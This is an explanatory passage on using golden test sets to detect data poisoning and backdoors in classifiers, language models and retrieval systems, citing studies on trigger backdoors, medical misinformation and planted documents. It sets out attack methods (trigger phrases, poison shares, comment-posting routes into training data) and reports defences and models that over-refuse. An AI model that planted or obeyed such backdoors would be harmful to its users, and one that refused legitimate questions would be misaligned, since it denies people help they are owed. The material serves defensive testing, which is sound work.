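The number of neighbours needed depends on what share of similar messages the poisoning affects. If it makes the filter fail on 30% of them, a slice of 28 has a 95% chance of containing at least five failures. Five failures are enough for an alarm if the team tests only this slice and the filter doesn't also correct any earlier mistakes in it. If the poisoning affects only 5% of similar messages, the slice needs about 180 messages for the same chance.

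Testing more neighbours doesn't help if the attacker confines the damage to the target. Suciu and colleagues found no clear separation between harming one image and harming its class, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, so precise attacks may be difficult. But their experiments used one small network from 2018, and the result may not hold for others. The team must also limit itself to a few valuable targets, such as bids for large contracts or the faces of people with access to a vault.

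### Testing suspected triggers

The golden dataset can also test for a backdoor if the team has an idea of the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer measured the success of their backdoor by putting the white square on test images and counting how many got the attacker's label. A team can do the same with its golden examples:

1. Collect possible triggers, such as an odd phrase that occurs in many training messages from new accounts.
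2. Add each one to copies of golden examples whose right answer it shouldn't change, and keep the copies in a slice of their own.
3. Run the baseline and the candidate on the copies and on the originals.
4. Check whether the candidate's answers to the copies shift toward one label while the baseline's do not.

The baseline matters because adding something to an input can disrupt a clean model's predictions too. When Esfandiari and colleagues compared a clean CIFAR-10 model with itself, their test still flagged 9.8% of the patched images, because the model rated no label as plausible for them.

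This check needs very few examples if the team guesses the trigger correctly. If a backdoor works on 97% of inputs, ten copies with the trigger added will almost certainly reveal it. But the trigger is hard to guess. A 3 × 3 pixel square has 676 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image, and if each pixel can have any of 256 shades of grey, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible patterns for each position. The model may also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, which would make the search easier. The team still can't try every pattern, so a clean result rules out only the triggers that it tested.

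### Screening the training data

Verified examples can also help a team search the training data without relying on the model's score. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that starts from a small number of training examples that somebody has checked. Unlike most earlier defences, it uses examples known to be poisoned as well as clean ones. The poisoned examples show what to look for, whereas a defence that relies only on clean examples has to treat everything unusual as suspect.

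In the first of its two stages, SAGE trains a network to turn images into lists of numbers, so that images of the same class get similar lists. This training uses CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs, because a few dozen verified examples would not be nearly enough. In each step, the network predicts the classes of some images from their similarity to others with known labels.

SAGE then compares every image in the suspect data with the verified examples and takes a weighted vote:

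poison score = sum of (*weight* × *g*) / sum of *weights*, with *weight* = exp(*τ* × *similarity*)

Here *g* is 1 for a verified poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. The network learns *τ* in the first stage, and it controls how much the closest examples dominate. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example, and of 0.5 and 0.4 to two clean ones. Its poison score is 0.82 with *τ* = 5, but 0.44 with *τ* = 1, because the less similar examples get more weight.

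The vote doesn't fit any new parameters to the verified examples, so it can't overfit them as an ordinary classifier would. This is why SAGE needs so few verified examples. According to Han and colleagues, De-Pois assumes by default that 20% of the training data is verified, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. De-Pois's accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks to 0.5%.

The researchers tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet against seven attacks that leave the labels correct, three that target a single image and four that use a trigger. Against the single-image attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, or 1,000 images, so at most about 520 clean images were lost. After retraining on the remaining data, the model gave the attacker's answer in at most 5% of cases.

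In the reported backdoor experiments, no other defence suppressed the attacks without discarding too much data. One competing method lowered the attack success rate much further than the rest, but it removed so many images that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. Comparisons of such methods therefore need to include the amount of discarded data and the final accuracy as well as the attack success rate.

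SAGE needs a few poisoned examples that someone has already found. Simply looking through the data is unlikely to uncover them if the changes are as subtle as those that inspectors missed in the study by Zeng and colleagues. Han and colleagues expect the examples to come from forensic work, incident response or careful expert inspection. The method is therefore much more useful to a team that has traced part of an attack and wants to find the rest than to a team with no sign that anything is wrong.

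The verified clean examples also have to cover every class equally, and the researchers found that this balance mattered more than the number of examples. They trained the first stage on photographs that broadly resemble those under attack. A mail company would need a comparable network for text, and good results on small photographs don't show that the method would work on text.

The company should also collect separate verified examples for this screening, because selecting training messages by their similarity to golden ones would fit the next filter to the golden dataset used to test it.

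## Golden datasets for language models

A spam filter gives one of two answers, so a program can compare each answer with a label. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so each example in its golden dataset needs a pass rule instead of a label. The rule lists what a correct answer must and must not contain. A person or another model has to apply the rule, and the team has to allow for answers that vary between attempts.

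### Writing pass rules

Take a shop that gives refunds only with proof of purchase, and a prompt in which a customer asks for a refund without it. At least four kinds of answer are possible:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Right | A bank statement will do if the receipt is lost |
| The attacker's answer | The shop will refund the money without any proof |
| Another wrong answer | The shop never gives refunds |
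| Refusal | The assistant can't discuss refunds |

The team should count successful attacks separately from refusals and other wrong answers. Yingyan He (2026) did this in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a thesis on a system that answers questions about British building standards. Each of the thesis's 150 test questions is tied to a specific provision, such as the width of an escape stair. An attack counts as successful only if the answer contains the attacker's value, contains none of the correct values, and isn't a refusal.

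Refusals need their own column because a defence that refuses most questions can look successful if only the attack success rate is reported. One defence in the thesis checked each answer against the documents it cited and withheld any answer it couldn't confirm. Every set-up that included this check met the thesis's target for reducing attacks, but did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. The check also lowered accuracy by up to 74 points when nothing had been poisoned.

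Refusing is sometimes correct, for example when a user asks for help with a crime, so the team has to specify in the pass rule which outcome it wants.

A rule that checks only for the right value can also be too lenient. In one of He's attacks, the poisoned documents contained a false announcement of an amendment to the regulations. The system repeated it in all 18 answers, but many still passed because they contained the right value. Graders can't rely on how confident an answer sounds either. In another test, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points but reduced the share of strongly worded answers by only 4.3 points.

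### Keeping the grader fixed

Experts can grade a few hundred answers by hand, but a team that tests every new version will probably want a model to do most of the grading. One study compared a strict written rule with a grading model from a different provider, which was given neither the rule nor any information about whether an answer came from a poisoned system. The two methods gave the same grade to 50 of 58 explanatory answers, or 86%.

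Grading errors make a drop look smaller, just as wrong labels do. If the grader were wrong about 14% of the answers, a real drop of 30 points would show up as about 22. (The written rule may have been wrong in some of the eight disagreements, so 14% isn't a measured error rate.)

That holds only if the same grader marks both models. Suppose the baseline and the candidate each answer 85% of the questions correctly, but the team has switched to a stricter grader in between:

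| | Right answers it fails | Wrong answers it passes | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader, marking the baseline | 2% | 10% | 84.8% |
| New grader, marking the candidate | 8% | 5% | 79.0% |

The candidate seems to have lost almost six points, though it has not become worse. A provider may update a grading model without the team noticing, and human graders become stricter or more lenient with practice. The team should therefore record the grader's exact version and instructions, and keep every graded answer. If the team has to change the grader, it can have the new one grade the baseline's stored answers as well.

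The grader shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. Mixing in a sample of answers that experts have already marked will show whether the grader's marking has drifted.

### Asking the same question several times

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so a model may pass a question once and fail it the next time. Asking the question several times gives the team a better estimate of how often the model passes it, but no information about questions the team didn't ask.

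For *n* questions with *k* answers each,

standard deviation of the score = √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*)

Here *B* is the variance in the true pass rate between questions. *W* is the average variance within a question, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a question the model passes with probability *p*. Only the contribution of *W* shrinks when the team collects more answers per question.

Suppose an assistant passes half of all refund questions every time and the other half 60% of the time. Its average pass rate is 80%, *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.12.

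| Questions | Answers to each | Answers to grade | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 points |

Collecting ten answers to each question removes nearly half of the noise, but collecting another 90 removes little more. A set of 500 answers is much more useful if each answers a different question than if many answer the same one.

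When two models answer the same questions, much of the variance between questions cancels out, but some remains because poisoning won't affect every question equally. If it changes the answers to 30% of refund questions, a slice of 50 will contain 15 affected questions on average, but could easily contain 12 or 18. Repeating the questions doesn't change how many in the slice are affected or reduce training-run noise.

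Counting repeated answers separately can also make the paired test misleading. If a model always passed one question and now always fails it, ten attempts give ten new errors and no new right answers. Treating these as ten examples would give a *p*-value of about 0.001, although the result has changed on only one question. The team should first reduce the attempts to one result per question, such as the most common outcome.

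Recording only the most common outcome is a mistake for dangerous answers, because a model that gives lethal advice once in 20 attempts would nearly always pass. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, asked for 32 answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the harmful command. 32 attempts give an 81% chance of seeing an answer that occurs once in 20. More attempts also produce more false alarms, since a harmless slip that occurs once in 200 answers would show up in 15% of the questions. Both models need the same number of attempts.

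### Medical misinformation and standard benchmarks

Developers often test language models on benchmarks, which are public sets of questions that many teams use. Two medical studies show that benchmarks can reveal little about poisoning on a particular topic.

The better-known study is by Alber, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency, describes it as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. That dataset was the Pile, a large collection of text that includes medical literature. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, which quotes the study, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with vaccine misinformation. That is 0.001% of the text, and it took 2,000 false articles.

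The researchers measured the harm by giving the models prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, says that the most popular open medical benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models.

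A golden dataset about vaccines might have done better, but this is an inference from the study's harmful-answer test, which resembles such a dataset and separated poisoned models from clean ones. That test's prompts were designed to provoke bad answers, however, and ordinary questions about vaccines might have shown less of a difference.

The size of the slice would matter too. If 4.8% means percentage points, about one answer in 20 became harmful, and a team with 20 slices would need roughly 290 vaccine questions for a reliable alarm. If it means a relative increase, the change is probably too small for any golden dataset to detect. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers contained errors at this level of poisoning, and a 4.8% relative increase that ends at 7% is a rise of only about a third of a percentage point. TechSpot also reports more harmful content on medical subjects that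 the attack hadn't targeted, so questions on other topics might have revealed some of the damage.

The other study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), gives direct evidence about questions on the poisoned topic. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case answers about patients' notes. They trained some versions on sound answers and others on answers that discouraged vaccination or recommended dangerous drug combinations or needless scans.

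| | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| MedQA benchmark (vaccine versions) | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| MedMCQA benchmark (vaccine versions) | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| PubMedQA benchmark (vaccine versions) | 64.3% | 62.3% |

Twenty questions about vaccination would have exposed the vaccine attack. A fall of 79 percentage points means about 16 new failures among those 20 questions, and nine are enough to trigger an alarm even with 20 slices.

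Yang and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that poisoning has little or no effect on the benchmarks. The fall of 3.7 points on MedMCQA is nearly four times its standard error, so the choice of questions can't easily explain it. Noise between training runs might explain it, though the three clean versions differed by only 1.2 points on that benchmark. On PubMedQA the clean versions differed by about six points, so a fall of two points there is meaningless. A careful team might have noticed the fall on MedMCQA, but nothing in the benchmarks would have pointed them to vaccines.

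This was also a heavy attack, because these versions learnt only from poisoned answers. The harmful recommendations became less frequent when the share of poisoned answers was smaller, so the result is weak evidence about whether 20 questions would reveal an attack as diluted as the one on the Pile.

### Backdoors from about 250 documents

An attacker who wants to add false text to a huge training set has to know how much is needed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a simple backdoor requires poisoning a fixed share of the data. If it did, larger models would need more poison because they learn from more text.

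The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They used three random seeds for each combination and trained 72 models in all.

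The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
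| Poisoned documents | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the training text | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Gibberish after the trigger | yes | yes |

The largest models had seen over 20 times more clean text, and it did not protect them.

Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. In further experiments, a trigger made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Phrases that looked like the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor, which makes it hard to find by testing rough guesses. In the fine-tuning experiments, standard benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor either.

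Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

The finding doesn't necessarily apply to false beliefs, because false claims about vaccines compete with a great many true ones in the training text, while a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in it. According to TechSpot, Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, with two trillion tokens of training text, would take 40,000 articles. That is the same share of the training text as before, but 20 times as many articles. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 might be enough for this model too.

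Two studies from 2026 address some of these questions. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make a model run a harmful command on the user's computer, and found that it survived three further stages of clean training. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of the prompts. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4%, though this result comes from a single training run. A complex backdoor that has to survive later training therefore seems to need far more than 250 poisoned documents, at least in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

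The more surprising result came from using file paths that contained a company's name as the trigger. The company's own staff would type these paths without any help from the attacker. The trigger worked on 92.7% of the prompts with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. It worked equally well on paths that hadn't appeared in the poisoned documents. On tests without the trigger, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones.

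A defender has a better chance of detecting the poisoning if the trigger is ordinary rather than rare. If the targeted company builds its golden dataset from its staff's everyday requests, the dataset will probably contain the trigger. The model's developer, who knows nothing about that company's files, would still see normal scores.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison without a trigger. They first estimated how often a comment posted under a web page ends up in training data:

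3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers simulated the steps and posted nothing on real sites.

They then trained models on text that favoured one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 points in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Clean fine-tuning reduced this shift to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest under 15%. The poison therefore faded more in larger models, whereas the backdoors of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with model size. The two studies used different kinds of poison and different measures,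 and neither tested models as large as those now in use.

### A customer-support assistant

Suppose a retailer of household appliances fine-tunes a language model on 50,000 past conversations between customers and its support staff. Fraudsters have bribed a few people at an outside call centre to approve refunds without proof of purchase, and the data includes those conversations. The many honest conversations offer little protection. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to obey a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

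The retailer has a golden dataset with 80 questions about refunds, 80 about competitors' products and 80 about safety. It compares the fine-tuned assistant with the unmodified model. Both receive the company's written policies with each question, so that the unmodified model has a fair chance. The retailer asks each question five times and records the most common outcome:

| Slice | Model | Right | Attacker's answer | Other wrong answer | Refusal |
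|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Unmodified | 72 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Refunds | Fine-tuned | 55 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| Competitors | Unmodified | 66 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Competitors | Fine-tuned | 70 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Safety | Unmodified | 68 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Safety | Fine-tuned | 50 | 0 | 4 | 26 |

("Attacker's answer" means a refund without proof, unfounded praise for a rival, or dangerous advice.)

The model gives 17 fewer right answers about refunds and 18 fewer about safety, so an accuracy score alone would make the two problems look alike. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately shows the difference. Nearly all the new refund errors are the one answer that would make fraudsters money. On safety questions, the model now refuses where it used to answer correctly, probably because staff are told to refer customers to a technician. The retailer may still want to fix the refusals, because a customer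 who smells gas needs an answer immediately.

The refund slice caught this attack because it includes customers without proof of purchase. Other attacks would be harder to find:

| Poisoning | Would the comparison show it? |
|---|---|
| Many conversations recommend a rival's products | Yes, if the shift is large |
| A few conversations give dangerous advice about one heater | Only if a question covers that heater or the damage spreads to similar ones |
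| The assistant approves any refund when the customer uses a secret phrase | No, unless a question contains the phrase |
| The unmodified model was already poisoned | No, because both models give the same bad answers |

Graf and colleagues measured a shift of 2.6 points after fine-tuning. A shift that small would change about two answers in a slice of 80, too few to distinguish from chance. It may help to measure shifts as they did, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two texts that differ only in which company they favour. A team that can read these probabilities needs no grader and can detect a change before it alters the written answer.

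The last row of the table suggests a weakness in using the unmodified model as the baseline, because fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model's answers. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the unmodified Llama-2 70B recommended vaccination for only 8.0% of patients. Fine-tuning on clean answers raised that to 86.6%, and fine-tuning on poisoned answers lowered it to 2.5%. The poisoned model was therefore only 5.5 percentage points below the unmodified model, but about 84 points below the model fine-tuned on clean answers.

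Golden datasets can also lead to false alarms. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on clean answers, the share of patients for whom it recommended MRI scans rose from 29.9% to 45.5%. A retailer that saw a change of that size might wrongly suspect an attack.

It also helps to compare the new assistant with a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on conversations from before the call centre was hired. Changes that clean fine-tuning normally causes will appear in both. Neither comparison can detect poison already in the original model, so each slice also needs a fixed minimum score, and the retailer could put the same questions to another developer's model.

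### When the documents change

Many companies keep their policies in a document store instead of fine-tuning a model on them. For each question, a program retrieves the most relevant passages and gives them to the model. An attacker who can add a document to the store can change the answers without changing the model. A team that runs its golden dataset only after training would miss this attack.

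A thesis by He measured such an attack on the building standards. The attack added five false passages to the store for each of the 150 questions, and the system gave the attacker's value for 33 of the questions. With only one false passage per question, the system still retrieved it every time.

The team should therefore rerun the set whenever documents change. This takes much less compute than a test after retraining, and the result is easier to interpret because the model hasn't changed, so there is no training-run noise. If the score falls after Tuesday's upload, the cause is very probably in Tuesday's documents, and the team can remove them one at a time without retraining.

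An attacker can write a false passage to target a single question, so the choice of test questions matters even more than usual. For example, a question about stair widths won't reveal a false passage about handrails. A team can start from the documents and write a question for every value or rule that would cause harm or cost money if it were wrong.

Legitimate updates also change the correct answers. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, the assistant should fail the old pass rule, so the team has to update the rule when it changes the document. If the team records which version of a document each rule relies on, it can more easily tell an outdated rule from a poisoned answer.

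After removing a bad document, the team should run the set again, because traces of the document can remain. The system in He's thesis also builds a map of the people, things and rules that its documents mention, with a short description of each. A filter blocked passages from documents that weren't on an approved list, but in 14 of the 16 cases that could be measured, the wording of an unlisted document still reached the model through those descriptions.
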